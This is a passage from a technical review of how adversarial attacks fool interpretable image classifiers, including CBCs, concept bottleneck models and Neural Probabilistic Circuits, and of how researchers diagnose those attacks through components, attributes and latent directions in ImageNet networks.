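The attack did this with faint noise over the background, which reduced the contrast between the digit and its surroundings. The pictures of evidence against the 4 show that the upper part of the digit no longer produced a clear detection, so required components were partly missing. They also show weak signs of a stroke at the top and bottom, where the description rules strokes out. Saralajew and colleagues report a similar pattern for the wrong class. This diagnosis is reasonable but much vaguer than the first. Lower contrast and many weaker detections amount to a general loss of quality, which gives little idea of why the classifier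 output one particular digit.

### Short descriptions and complete ones

The margin loss, which is zero once the correct class leads by 0.3, helps explain why the descriptions turned out so differently. In the learned-weight network, one position with a weight of 0.3 can supply that entire lead, and training on this loss then does nothing to make the network learn a second difference between a 4 and a 9. In the equal-weight network, one position can supply at most 1/49, so the two descriptions must differ at 15 or more positions to reach 0.3. Saralajew and colleagues say the first network classifies with the lowest effort and "oversimplifies", which they see as typical of networks trained without constraints.

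The complete descriptions also have a drawback, because the equal-weight network cannot treat any region as irrelevant. An empty corner of the image counts as much as the centre. At a resolution of 7 by 7, different digits often overlap by around 50%, which gives every class a fairly high score before any attack. A clean score of 0.8 therefore leaves a smaller margin over the wrong classes than it might suggest.

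The experiment does not show that complete descriptions are safer. An attacker has to change more of a complete description, but changing eight positions may be no harder than changing one if background noise affects all of them at once. The main paper gives neither the size of the two perturbations nor an adversarial accuracy for either network, and a first robustness evaluation is in the supplement.

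### Why a faint mark counted as a stroke

Saralajew and colleagues concluded that both networks rely on non-robust features of the extractor, since both were highly sensitive to changes in the background. They took this as support for Ilyas and colleagues. The two images clearly show this sensitivity, but they are not enough to support the conclusion, because Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature by its average behaviour over a dataset. A top stroke is also a sensible way to tell a 9 from a 4. An explanation should account for why the network detected a top stroke from such a faint mark.

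One possible cause is cosine similarity, which compares only directions. If the extractor were linear, a stroke at 5% of full brightness on a black background would match a stroke component as well as a bright stroke. In an empty region, even very faint noise determines the direction. Noise can also weaken the match for a real stroke. If the stroke's features have length 1 and match the component perfectly, adding unrelated noise of length 0.5 lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.89.

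The real extractor is not linear, so this could hold only approximately, and Saralajew and colleagues did not test it in the paper. They listed better detection functions among their open questions. In 2024 they returned to the design and tried functions that fall off exponentially with distance, which would distinguish a faint stroke from a bright one, but they could not train these reliably on top of a deep feature extractor.

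Overlap between features could also cause the error. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that classes with shared visual features get overlapping internal directions, and that the resulting interference persists across training runs. A 4 and a 9 share most of their strokes. If this is the cause, retraining the same network from a new random start would probably not remove the weakness. The component pictures are consistent with either cause because they cover only the steps after the extractor.

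### The missing restoration test

To say that a changed detection caused the error is to predict that undoing the change would undo the error. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the general method, which overwrites some of a network's internal values with values saved from a run on another input and observes the effect on the output. For the two MNIST networks, the test could go as follows:

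1. Attack a few thousand correctly classified digits, and save all 392 detection probabilities before and after each attack.
2. For each digit, write down which detections the pictures blame.
3. Put only those detections back to their clean values, recompute the class scores, and count how often the original label returns.
4. Do the same with equally many detections chosen at random.

On the published 4, the result for the learned-weight network is nearly certain in advance. If the attack changed only one position, restoring it gives the head exactly the clean input, so the label must return. It would be more informative to measure how often restoring one position is enough across many digits. For the equal-weight network, the useful measure would be how many detections must be restored before the network classifies the image as a 4 again. An explanation could name 5 detections, but if it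 took 200, "lower contrast" might be the best description available.

The boundary attack makes step 3 too easy to pass. It leaves the image barely on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so undoing the change in almost any detection that helped the attack can restore the correct label, and the test would confirm nearly any explanation. PGD would be a better choice because it keeps going after the label flips and often gives the wrong class a large lead.

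Another safeguard is to run the test in both directions. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls these denoising, which puts clean values into the corrupted run, and noising, which puts corrupted values into the clean run. The two can give different results. In the earlier example with unequal weights, restoring either the corner or the top stroke brings back the 4. But inserting either attacked value alone into the clean run still gives a 4, with a margin of 0.50 for the corner and 0.05 for the stroke. Each change would look decisive if we only used denoising, but the noising results show that the attack needed both.

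Researchers have since run such tests on attacked image classifiers, though not on CBCs. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, ran ordinary networks on clean images but replaced the values in a few first-layer channels with values from attacked images. (A channel is the output of one learned filter.) They used a variant of PGD and only images that the networks had classified correctly. In a CIFAR-10 network, replacing 3 particular channels out of 16 lowered accuracy by 98 percentage points, while most other sets of three had little effect. In a network for telling 3s from 7s, accuracy didn't drop seriously until almost half of the 16 channels were replaced.

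Their results also depended on the attack. With Carlini-Wagner and with HopSkipJump, which like the boundary attack uses only the model's outputs, accuracy collapsed only when they replaced almost all the channels. A likely reason is that these attacks search for the smallest perturbation that works, so the image is only just misclassified. The channel sets ranked in nearly the same order by their effect on the outputs for all three attacks. This is encouraging for explanations of which parts matter most, but less so for a claim that one part was enough.

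Coppola and Lee argue that measuring how strongly a channel reacts to an attack does not reveal whether it causes the failure. A study of radar images shows how much reaction and causal effect can differ, although it involved no attacker. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied a network that reconstructs hidden parts of a scene, and how a grainy noise called speckle worsens the reconstruction. Thirty-six neurons responded selectively to speckle, but restoring them to their clean values made the reconstruction slightly worse. Restoring 64 other neurons, about 2% of one layer, recovered 44.1% of the loss.

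The head of a CBC offers some protection against this mistake because its formula gives the weight of every detection, but the extractor offers none. Finding out which pixels or early filters raised the top-stroke detection would require intervening there as well, for example by erasing the marks in the top bar while leaving the rest of the perturbation in place.

Component-level tests can be run on a large number of cases. Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, took 25,820 tiny timing changes that altered a speech classifier's answer, and for each one put clean values back at seven places in the network, one at a time. Dikmen notes that a success shows the clean values at that place are sufficient to restore the answer, but other places might do equally well, and the trouble may have started earlier. *From Approximation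 to Emergence* (2026) calls for several kinds of evidence together: restoring a part brings the behaviour back, removing the part destroys it, and both effects hold on new examples. By these standards, the 2019 diagnosis, which predates most of this work, is a well-specified hypothesis.

### What the reviewers doubted

One of three anonymous reviewers of the paper by Saralajew and colleagues for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, had expected generic parts that combine into objects but found components that looked like whole training examples. This criticism is fair for the networks with full-size components. With ten components for ten digits, training nearly always produced one complete digit per class, so the network was in effect matching an image to its most similar prototype. The criticism applies less to the attack experiment, where the patches did resemble strokes and arcs.

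Another reviewer thought that extracting features and detecting components was "more like a black box", and called the models a "wrapper around existing neural approaches". This objection matters for the attack explanation because those are the steps that turned the faint mark into a stroke. In 2024 Saralajew and colleagues largely agreed, writing that nobody can say why a deep network places two images close together in latent space, and that calling such classifiers interpretable is therefore "misleading". They added that users' expectations may shape how they interpret the components, and that the field still lacks quantitative ways to check.

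The same reviewer objected that the work relied on MNIST, where a component can be as simple as a single pixel, and doubted that the approach would be relevant to colour photographs or traffic signs. The top stroke of a 9 is easy to name and people agree on where it belongs, but few parts of a photographed animal are as clearly defined.

The reviewers wrote surprisingly little about the attack. One found the method for generating the adversarial images poorly explained, and another found the section on interpretation too long and complex. None asked whether the explanation was correct or how to test it. The conference accepted the paper by Saralajew and colleagues as "novel and interesting", and described its evidence as only "potentially interpretable".

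### The ImageNet version

The published paper also includes a CBC for ImageNet, which answers some of these doubts. Its feature extractor is a ResNet-50, a standard pretrained network that the researchers kept frozen. They cropped the centre of five photographs from each of the 1,000 classes and used the extractor's outputs for these crops as starting points for 5,000 components. The finished network processed about 370 images per second, as fast as an ordinary ResNet-50, so the reasoning head adds almost no running time. The network's accuracy was modest, but the researchers had done no tuning and were confident that further work could raise it.

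Some classes share components. The second most required component for the dalmatian also supports the giant panda, and the fifth also supports the hyena, the snow leopard and the English setter. This is some evidence that not every component is just a stored example of one class.

The ImageNet version makes the problem of the opaque extractor worse. Its components exist only as numbers in latent space, whereas the MNIST components are small images that anyone can look at. To show an ImageNet component, the researchers searched the training photographs for the place where the component's detection probability was highest and printed that crop. A component displayed this way will always look like a piece of a training example, whatever else it responds to.

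The starting values also affect how to read the counts of strong components. Saralajew and colleagues gave each class an initial positive reasoning probability of at least 0.75 for its own five components, and training ended with an average of 5.2 components per class above that level. The number of required parts therefore stayed close to its initial value, although some of the parts changed. The negative probabilities all started below 0.19, so the heavy reliance on absent parts came from training.

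The formula includes so many absences that the required parts barely affect the score. If all five went from fully detected to undetected, the score of an average class would drop by less than 0.003, while training aimed for a lead of 0.1. Saralajew and colleagues did not analyse an attack on this network. They also could not have used the same heatmaps to show where in a photograph an attack took effect, because global max pooling in this network removed the map of positions on which they had located the false top stroke.

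## Traffic signs and digit sums: attacks followed through named attributes

The ImageNet components exist only as numbers, and even with the MNIST patches, someone had to look at them and decide what they resembled. Attributes avoid this problem because people name them in advance and label them in the training images. If an attack changes "red" to "blue", nobody has to guess what the component stands for, and the label shows whether the detection is right.

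### A painted bunting with a white belly

Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, attacked ordinary classifiers and used attributes to describe what had changed. They extended the work later that year in *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019). They trained a matrix to turn the numbers a network computes just before its answer into a list of attribute values. A second classifier compares this list with the lists that people had annotated for each class and picks the best match.

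For a clean photograph of a painted bunting, the key attributes were a red belly and a blue head, but after an attack made the network classify it as a herring gull, they were a white belly and a white head. Another attack made the network classify a red-winged blackbird as a red-faced cormorant. Heatmaps of the important pixels looked much the same before and after this attack, but the value for "orange wing" fell and the value for "red head" rose.

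Gulshad and colleagues then ran a separate object detector, which the attack had not targeted, to look for the attributes in the attacked images. It found attributes that the right and wrong classes share, such as a brown wing, but not attributes that only the wrong class has, such as a multicoloured breast. The attack had moved the network's internal values towards the wrong class without visibly changing the bird.

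These attributes are translated from the attacked network's internal numbers, and the network did not use them to reach its answer. They describe the change but don't show what caused the error. Some of the match with the wrong class is also guaranteed, because a classifier that picks the best-matching list answers "gull" only when the predicted attributes match the gull's list best.

At an L∞ limit of 0.01, the ordinary classifier's accuracy on the CUB bird photographs fell from 81% to 31%, while the attribute-based classifier lost only about 20 percentage points. Gulshad and colleagues suggest that bird species share so many attributes that an attack has to change many of them. But they computed the attack against the ordinary classifier, so the attribute-based one was not attacked directly.

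### False attributes under a correct label

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts named attributes and then predicts the class from them alone. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) attacks such models by changing the predicted attributes while keeping the predicted class the same. In its example, the model still gives a perturbed knee X-ray the correct severity grade but reports large bone spurs that are not there. A doctor who trusted the explanation might order treatment for the spurs.

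The attacks were designed to remove attributes (erasure), add false ones (introduction) or do both at once (confounding). The table gives the share of targeted attributes that the erasure attack removed. For the X-rays, whose attributes have continuous values, it gives the share that the attack changed by a large amount.

| Training method | Digits | Birds (CUB) | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
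| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| With the proposed defence | 18% | 23% | 1% |

Joint training fits the attribute detectors and the class predictor together, while sequential training fits the detectors first and then keeps them fixed. Sinha and colleagues think joint training is more vulnerable because it lets detectors pick up accidental correlations with the class, though they did not test this explanation separately. Their defence, a form of adversarial training aimed at the attributes, raised the class error on CUB from 19% with joint training to 28%.

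The confounding attack on CUB reduced the overlap between the old and new attribute lists (shared attributes divided by all attributes in either) to only 0.20 without changing the label. Comparing attributes before and after an attack can therefore turn up many changes that had no effect on the label, and only the weights in the class predictor show which ones mattered.

### Whether a bottleneck helps

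Researchers disagree about whether a bottleneck makes the predicted class harder to attack. Rasheed and colleagues reported in 2024 that CBMs resist weak and moderate attacks better than ordinary networks, which seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that the attributes are fragile. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that the results differ because Rasheed's group measured the robustness of the class and Sinha's measured that of the attributes.

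To compare the effects, they used an image generator that contains a layer of named attributes. They could shift the generator's input slightly, which changes the whole picture smoothly, or switch chosen attributes on or off before the generator drew the picture. Under gradient-based attacks on generated birds, the CBM was more robust than an ordinary classifier when the attacker shifted the input, but less robust when the attacker switched attributes. Adding more attributes did not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues suspect that extra attributes can make a CBM less stable when they are correlated, although the measured differences were under one percentage point. These experiments used generated images and did not test small changes to the pixels of real photographs.

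Peng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning*, studied models that use attributes to recognise classes they have never seen in training, such as identifying a zebra as a horse-like animal with stripes. Three recent models were vulnerable to attacks on both the class and the attributes. They also found that some attacks looked more successful than they were. These models favour familiar classes, so their users subtract a fixed amount from the scores of those classes. Under an ordinary attack, the original amount no longer worked and accuracy collapsed, but the models still did fairly well with a different amount. Much of the failure therefore came from how this amount was set, which an explanation based only on attributes would miss.

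### A no-entry sign turns blue

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, followed attacks through a CBM whose final step is a probability calculation. A Neural Probabilistic Circuit (NPC) has two parts. Neural networks look at the image x and give probabilities for each attribute, such as 0.9 for red and 0.1 for blue. A probabilistic circuit, which is a network of sums and products learned from the training labels, gives the probability of each class for any combination of attribute values. The NPC puts them together as

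P(y | x) = Σ_a P(y | a) · Π_k P(a_k | x).

The sum runs over every combination a of attribute values. The product weights each combination by its probability given the image, and P(y | a) is the probability of class y given that combination.

Chen and Zhao illustrate an attack with a no-entry sign, whose attributes are red, circle and slash. The attack lowers the probability of red, and the weight moves to the combination of blue, circle and slash. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

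| Combination | Weight before | Weight after | Probability of "no entry" | Probability of a certain blue sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, circle, slash | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Blue, circle, slash | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Before the attack, "no entry" scores 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 and the blue sign scores 0.07. Afterwards they score 0.36 and 0.56, so the answer changes to the blue sign. Restoring the colour probabilities restores the original scores exactly. If an attack changes two attributes, there is no unique way to divide the change in the scores between them, because the formula multiplies their probabilities. One can still restore the attributes one at a time.

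The second row is important because the circuit's answer for a blue circle with a slash is close to a guess if the training data contain few or no examples of that combination. The error occurs only if the colour is wrong and the circuit handles the unfamiliar combination badly.

### What the bound covers

Chen and Zhao prove a limit on how far an attack can move the class probabilities. They measure change by the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one set of probabilities into the other. In the example, the colour probabilities changed by 0.7 and the class probabilities by 0.56. Averaged over images, with the worst allowed perturbation for each, the theorem states that

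change in class probabilities ≤ Σ_k change in the probabilities of attribute k.

The proof has two steps. First, each combination divides its weight among the classes in fixed proportions that sum to 1, so moving 0.7 of the weight between combinations can move at most 0.7 between classes. Second, a combination's weight is a product, so changing the attributes one at a time moves at most the sum of their separate changes. The second step assumes that the attributes are independent given the image.

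The theorem puts no limit on how much the attributes can change. If an attack moves a single attribute's probability entirely from one value to another, the bound is already 1, the most that any set of probabilities can change. This happens in the paper, where the strongest attacks cut accuracy on the targeted digit or facial feature to nearly zero. Making the bound useful would require restraining the detectors, for instance with a Lipschitz limit on how quickly their outputs can change as the pixels change. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) leaves a similar gap, since its main measure is the smallest change to the attribute scores, rather than to the pixels, that alters the class.

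The theorem supports the claim that the circuit cannot amplify an attack, which is weaker than Chen and Zhao's conclusion that an NPC's robustness depends only on its attribute detectors and not on the circuit. How much of the attack the circuit passes on can still vary. The best evidence of this is their own improved model, which keeps the detectors and the circuit and changes only how it combines them.

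### Correcting a wrong digit

The improved model, the robust NPC, uses an idea from error-correcting codes. If valid messages differ in enough places, a receiver can repair a damaged message by replacing it with the nearest valid one.

In one of the datasets, each image shows three handwritten digits and the class is their sum. Only ten combinations occur, including 6-3-7 (sum 16) and 9-6-8 (sum 23), and any two of them differ in all three places. Suppose an attack makes the first detector read the 6 in 6-3-7 as a 9. The result, 9-3-7, is not a valid combination, but it differs from 6-3-7 in one place and from 9-6-8 in two, so the robust NPC counts it towards 16. If the attack also makes the model read the 3 as a 6, the result is 9-6-7, which is closer to 9-6-8, so the model counts it towards 23, the wrong sum.

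In general, let d be the smallest number of attributes in which combinations from two different classes differ. The model can then tolerate r = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋ wrong attributes, where the brackets mean rounding down. Chen and Zhao call r the radius. A distance of 3 or 4 gives a radius of 1, and a distance of 5 gives a radius of 2. Each class has a neighbourhood N(c, r), made up of its own common combinations, V_c, and the rare or impossible ones within r changes of them. The score is

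score(y) = Σ_c P(a in N(c, r) | x) · Σ_{a in V_c} P(y | a),

which the model then rescales so that the scores sum to 1. The first factor adds up the weight in a whole neighbourhood, so it doesn't matter how an attack spreads the weight inside it. The second consults the circuit only about common combinations, where it has good data. If all other signs differed from the no-entry sign in at least three attributes, the weight of 0.8 on the blue circle with a slash would still count towards "no entry".

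A larger radius does not always help. When Chen and Zhao set the radius to 5 on images of five digits, every neighbourhood covered all possible combinations. The model then gave the same answer for every image and was right 29.9% of the time, with or without an attack.

### The tests

Chen and Zhao built four datasets and allowed only attribute combinations that keep the classes apart.

| Dataset | Attributes | Classes | Smallest distance | Radius | Clean accuracy, plain | Clean accuracy, robust |
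|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add3 | 3 digits | 10 sums | 3 | 1 | 99.32% | 99.37% |
| MNIST-Add5 | 5 digits | 7 sums | 5 | 2 | 99.40% | 99.51% |
| CelebA-Syn (generated faces) | 8 facial features | 10 groups | 4 | 1 | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| GTSRB-Sub (German traffic signs) | colour, shape, symbol, text | 4 groups | 3 | 1 | 99.57% | 99.49% |

They used white-box attacks, mainly PGD with 50 steps, and usually aimed them at one attribute at a time. The L∞ limit for digits and signs ranged from 0.03 to 0.11, and the upper end is more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. They compared the two NPCs with a standard CBM and with a model that learns logical rules over attributes.

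The plain and robust versions differed most on the digits. On MNIST-Add5 at a limit of 0.11, the plain NPC's accuracy fell below 40%, while the robust one's stayed above 80%. Both use the same detectors, so the attacked digit was equally wrong in both, and the difference in accuracy came from the final stage alone. This shows that a wrong digit does not have to produce a wrong sum. Much of the plain version's failure came from how it handled combinations it had hardly ever seen.

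The advantage depends on the radius, as the theory predicts. On MNIST-Add3, the robust version led the best alternative by up to 45 percentage points when the attacker targeted one digit. On MNIST-Add5, the lead was 37 points with two targeted digits. The lead tended to shrink when the attacker targeted more digits than the radius allows, but the robust version stayed ahead.

On the faces, the plain and robust versions were about equally hard to fool with PGD. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, both stayed near 100% on MNIST-Add3 and the faces, so the correction made a clear difference only on MNIST-Add5.

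### Attack propagation on traffic signs

The robust NPC did no better than the plain version, though it should have had an advantage because the traffic signs have a radius of 1 and the attacker targeted one attribute at a time. Both versions beat the other two models at small limits but lost that lead as the limit grew.

To find out why, Chen and Zhao attacked each attribute in turn at a limit of 0.11 and measured the accuracy of all the detectors. Attacking any one attribute also caused a large drop in accuracy on others, which they call attack propagation. This explains the missing advantage, because a model that can repair one wrong attribute fails when an attack on one attribute breaks two or three.

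They think the cause is that the detectors learned each other's cues. In this dataset, diamond-shaped signs are always white, so a network learning to recognise white can use the diamond outline as evidence. Suppose, for simplicity, that its score for white gives equal weight to how pale the sign is and how closely its outline resembles a diamond. An attacker who follows the gradient to lower this score changes pixels along the outline as well as on the surface. Although the attacker is targeting only colour, the perturbation erodes the outline, and the shape detector no longer finds a diamond.

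Other research makes this plausible. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes two studies of CBMs. In the first, from 2021, attribute detectors responded to the background as well as to the relevant part of the image. In the second, from 2024, they still reported certain attributes after researchers had covered the part of the image that contained them.

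The NPC has a separate small network for each attribute, so the damage could not have spread through shared internal features and must have come through the pixels. Training each detector separately therefore does not protect against this damage, because the correlation is in the images used to train all of them.

But correlation in the data cannot be the full explanation. In MNIST-Add5, no two of the ten combinations share a digit in the same place, so each digit determines the other four. This correlation is at least as strong as the one between diamonds and white. Yet an attack on one digit must usually have left most of the others readable, or the robust version could not have stayed above 80%. One likely difference is that the five digits occupy separate parts of the image, while the colour, shape and symbol of a sign overlap.

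A simpler explanation is that an attack on one detector might damage the others even if none had learned the wrong cue, because perturbations often transfer between networks trained on the same images and a limit of 0.11 is large. Two tests would help to separate these explanations. The first would add random noise of the same size and count how many detectors fail. The second would recolour a diamond sign blue, without any attack, and check whether the colour detector still outputs white.

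Chen and Zhao tested a repair in which they attacked one randomly chosen attribute in each round of training and taught the detectors to still give the correct values for all attributes. If a perturbation makes a white sign look less white to the network but leaves the label "diamond" in place, the shape detector learns to rely less on whiteness. After this training, an attack on one attribute did much less damage to the others, and both NPCs outperformed the other models at every limit. This improvement doesn't settle what caused the damage to the other attributes, because adversarial training makes detectors more resistant to perturbations in general.

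The attribute records show that the error correction's assumption failed, because more attributes were wrong than it was designed to repair. With an ordinary classifier, one would have seen only that accuracy on traffic signs fell, and might have concluded that the correction did not work. Every attribute here has a label, so researchers can count the errors and compare the count with the radius. In a CBC, the learned components have no names, so one can see that a detection rose from 0.2 to 0.7, but no label establishes which value is correct.

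The diagnosis also goes further than the one for the handwritten 4. It answers the evidence question for many images at once, offers a testable answer to the detector question, and led to a change in training, after which Chen and Zhao attacked the model again.

### Classes kept apart on purpose

The error correction works only because Chen and Zhao chose the attribute combinations. The full traffic-sign dataset has a smallest distance of 1, which gives a radius of 0, so no errors can be corrected. To reach a distance of 3, they merged 29 types of sign into four groups, one of which contains all the speed limits. An attack that turns a 30 into an 80 therefore doesn't count as an error. The no-entry sign from their example is not in the subset.

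The digit sums are similarly artificial. Only 10 of the 100,000 possible combinations of five digits occur, and any one digit identifies the combination. The robust NPC in effect takes a majority vote among five detectors that all carry the same information, a level of redundancy that few real tasks have.

Chen and Zhao suggest increasing the distance by adding new attributes or, more crudely, by listing an existing attribute several times. Repetition increases the distance, but a perturbation that fools one copy of a colour detector will fool them all. New attributes have the same problem to a lesser degree if their detectors rely on the same cues. The distance measures protection only when detectors fail independently, and attack propagation shows that they may fail together.

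The attacks also aimed only to make chosen attributes wrong, not the final class, so the reported accuracies may overstate the model's resistance to someone who wants a particular misclassification. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of changed attributes alone did not explain changes in a CBM's answers, and that how far its attribute scores moved was a better guide. An adaptive attack would run PGD on the robust NPC's own class score. It could then spread the perturbation over whichever three digits are easiest to make the model misread, or look for a traffic sign attribute that, when predicted wrongly, makes the others wrong too.

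## Attacks on ordinary ImageNet networks, broken down into internal directions

Most image classifiers have no list of components or attributes to compare before and after an attack. Researchers can instead search a trained network for directions in latent space that recur across many images, and treat them as components. If an attack mostly moves an image along a few of these directions, they might explain why the classifier fails.

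### Directions found after training

A layer of an image network outputs a grid of positions, with one number per channel at each position. In a layer with 512 channels, every position is therefore a list of 512 numbers. Matrix factorisation stacks these lists from many images into one large table A, and looks for a small set of directions M and a table of weights W such that

A ≈ W · M.

The list of channel values at each position is then approximately a weighted sum of the same few directions. Suppose a layer has two channels, three positions hold (4, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the directions are (2, 1) and (0, 1). The first position is twice the first direction, the second equals the first direction, and the third is three times the second direction. To find out what a direction stands for, researchers highlight the places in each image where its weight is high. If those places are usually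 windscreens, they call it a windscreen direction.

One version of the method, principal component analysis (PCA), subtracts the average list and then picks directions in order of how much of the remaining variation, or variance, they capture. Another, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), allows no negative numbers, so its directions can't cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to recognise.

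Mikriukov and colleagues used both on attacks against five standard ImageNet networks: VGG-11, SqueezeNet, MobileNetV3, ResNet18 and ResNet50. They took 50 photographs from each of eight classes (four kinds of vehicle, horses, zebras, oranges and bananas) and attacked each photograph towards each of the other seven classes. Doing this on each network with PGD, Carlini-Wagner and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is closely related to PGD, gave 42,000 attacked images. They also pasted ready-made adversarial patches, small visible pictures designed to make networks classify an image as a banana, onto the 400 clean photographs.

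### What reaches the deep layers

If f_L(x) stands for the activations of layer L on image x, the latent perturbation is

δ̃ = f_L(x + δ) − f_L(x).

The difference between an image's clean and attacked activations at layer L measures the effect of the pixel changes at that layer. Mikriukov and colleagues found that clean and attacked activations moved further apart with every layer they compared. In the last layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet, BIM and PGD reduced the cosine similarity between them to nearly 0.2, an angle of almost 80 degrees. Carlini-Wagner caused a smaller shift, as expected from its smaller perturbations.

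This is a problem for part-based classifiers that use such a network as their feature extractor. A CBC that measures cosine similarity would be comparing its components with a feature vector that had rotated most of the way to a right angle from its original direction, although the photograph looked the same.

The researchers then factorised clean and attacked images separately and compared the resulting directions. In ResNet18, clean fire trucks gave directions for the windscreen and for the bottom of the cabin. After BIM attacks towards "taxi", the windscreen direction responded to different areas, and a new direction appeared that they could not interpret. Stronger attacks replaced more directions. It is hard to tell how much of this change the attacks caused, because two separate factorisations can differ even on similar data.

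Factorising the latent perturbation avoids that problem. Mikriukov and colleagues counted the PCA directions needed to capture half of the perturbation's variance and reported the count as a share of the layer's channels. The shares ranged from 0.3% to 11.5%. The layers have very different widths, so it helps to convert these shares back into numbers of directions.

| Network | Channels | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Patch |
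|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 512 | 44 | 33 | 2 |
| SqueezeNet | 512 | 46 | 48 | 5 |
| MobileNetV3 | 960 | 36 | 22 | 7 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 59 | 53 | 6 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 55 | 27 | 6 |

The lowest shares all come from the patches, whose effects have a lot in common because the researchers pasted the same kind of patch onto every photograph. PGD needs roughly 40 to 60 directions in every network, and about 270 to 490 to capture 90% of the variance. Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that a few meaningful directions make up the perturbation, but even 50 would be too many for an explanation a person could follow. They also give no comparable count for clean activations or random noise, whose variance may be spread just as unevenly across directions.

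### Moving along one direction at a time

Variance measures how much the activations change, whether or not the change affects the answer. The more important experiment therefore tests the answer directly. The researchers used NMF to find three directions in the latent perturbations for a given attack. For each direction m, scaled to length 1, they kept only the part of the latent perturbation that points along m, added it gradually to the clean activations, and ran the remaining layers of the network. They compared

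f_rest(x̃ + γ · δ̃) with f_rest(x̃ + γ · (δ̃ · m) m),

where x̃ is the clean activation, f_rest is the rest of the network, and γ rises from 0 (no attack) to 1 (the full amount). If the latent perturbation at some position is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), the second version adds at most (3, 0) and leaves out the 4.

In attacks that made a network classify pickup trucks as bananas, one or two of the three directions, usually the two most prominent, raised the confidence in "banana" and lowered the confidence in "pickup", but more slowly than the full perturbation did. The third direction usually strengthened the original class. The pattern was similar for other networks and pairs of classes.

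A picture of the highlighted regions can only show that a direction is active in the attacked image. The interpolation test changes only the activations along that direction, so its result can contradict an explanation, as it did for the third direction. It is a version of the noising test described earlier, which puts attacked values into a clean run. Nobody ran the reverse test, which would remove the same directions from an attacked image to see whether the right label came back. Mikriukov and colleagues also report average confidences instead of the share of images whose label changed, and they did not try arbitrary directions of the same length as a control.

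One or two directions can push a network towards the wrong class, even though 50 directions capture only half the variance. One possible explanation is that most of the change an attack makes to the activations has little influence on the network's answer. Another is that PCA subtracts the average first, so if every attacked image shifts by the same amount towards "banana", that shift does not count as variance. This could also be why the PCA directions had a weaker effect than the NMF ones in the interpolation test.

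NMF also misses part of the perturbation. Because it cannot handle negative numbers, the researchers set every decrease in activation to zero before they ran it. A latent perturbation of (3, −4) becomes (3, 0), which removes the larger change. An attack on a fire truck presumably works in part by weakening the evidence for a fire truck, as the attack on the handwritten 4 did by turning a missing stroke into a present one, but NMF can find only the evidence that an attack adds. Mikriukov and colleagues suspect that the lost decreases explain the third direction's odd behaviour.

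### One target, similar directions

Different attacks on the same pair of classes produced similar directions. For example, when the original class was "zebra" and the target was "banana", each of the four attacks on ResNet18 produced one direction that pointed roughly the same way. The similarity between BIM and PGD is weak evidence because the two algorithms are nearly the same, but Carlini-Wagner works differently and still produced similar directions. The directions from patches were the most distinct.

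The original class had little effect on the internal directions of an attack. Attacks on ResNet50 towards "taxi" gave 63 directions, three for each combination of seven starting classes and three gradient attacks. About 40 of them fell into two large groups, and both groups included attacks that started from vehicles, animals and fruit.

Mikriukov and colleagues hope to use these shared directions to build defences. The result is less surprising than it looks, because the later layers of ResNet50 compute the taxi score in one particular way and every targeted attack is designed to raise that score, so the attacks should change the same activations. The result does rule out that each attack exploits a separate accidental weakness, but it doesn't show whether the shared direction represents wheels and yellow paint or a faint pattern that no person would connect with taxis. Comparing it with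 the directions that appear in clean photographs of taxis would help settle this.

All of these attacks were targeted. An untargeted attack can push each image toward whichever wrong class is closest, so its directions might vary much more from image to image.

### Explanations that depend on example images

Researchers have to inspect the directions from a factorisation before they can name them. A popular alternative starts with a named concept, such as "striped". Researchers collect images of striped things and a set of random images, then train a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction that points from the random side to the striped side. The researchers then measure how quickly the network's output for "zebra" rises as the activations of zebra photographs move along this vector. A fast rise suggests that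 the network uses stripes to recognise zebras.

Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, used PGD to change each of 40 striped example images by at most 8/255 per pixel value, so that its activations moved towards the average for 1,000 unrelated photographs. They did not change the network or the photographs of zebras. The striped score for zebras in four layers of an ImageNet network fell from between 0.66 and 0.90 to between 0.29 and 0.42. A person who did not know about the attack would conclude that stripes matter much less to the network than they do.

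The attack can also create evidence that a concept matters. When Brown and Kvinge pushed pictures of corgis towards the activations of honeycomb textures, "corgi" became an important concept for recognising honeycombs. Perturbations they computed on one network also lowered the zebra score in two others with different designs, in almost all the layers they tested, so an attacker may not need access to the network being explained.

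Some of these explanations are fragile even without an attack. In one of the four layers, random noise on the striped pictures lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.62, more than half the drop the attack caused. In the other three, noise lowered it by at most 0.08.

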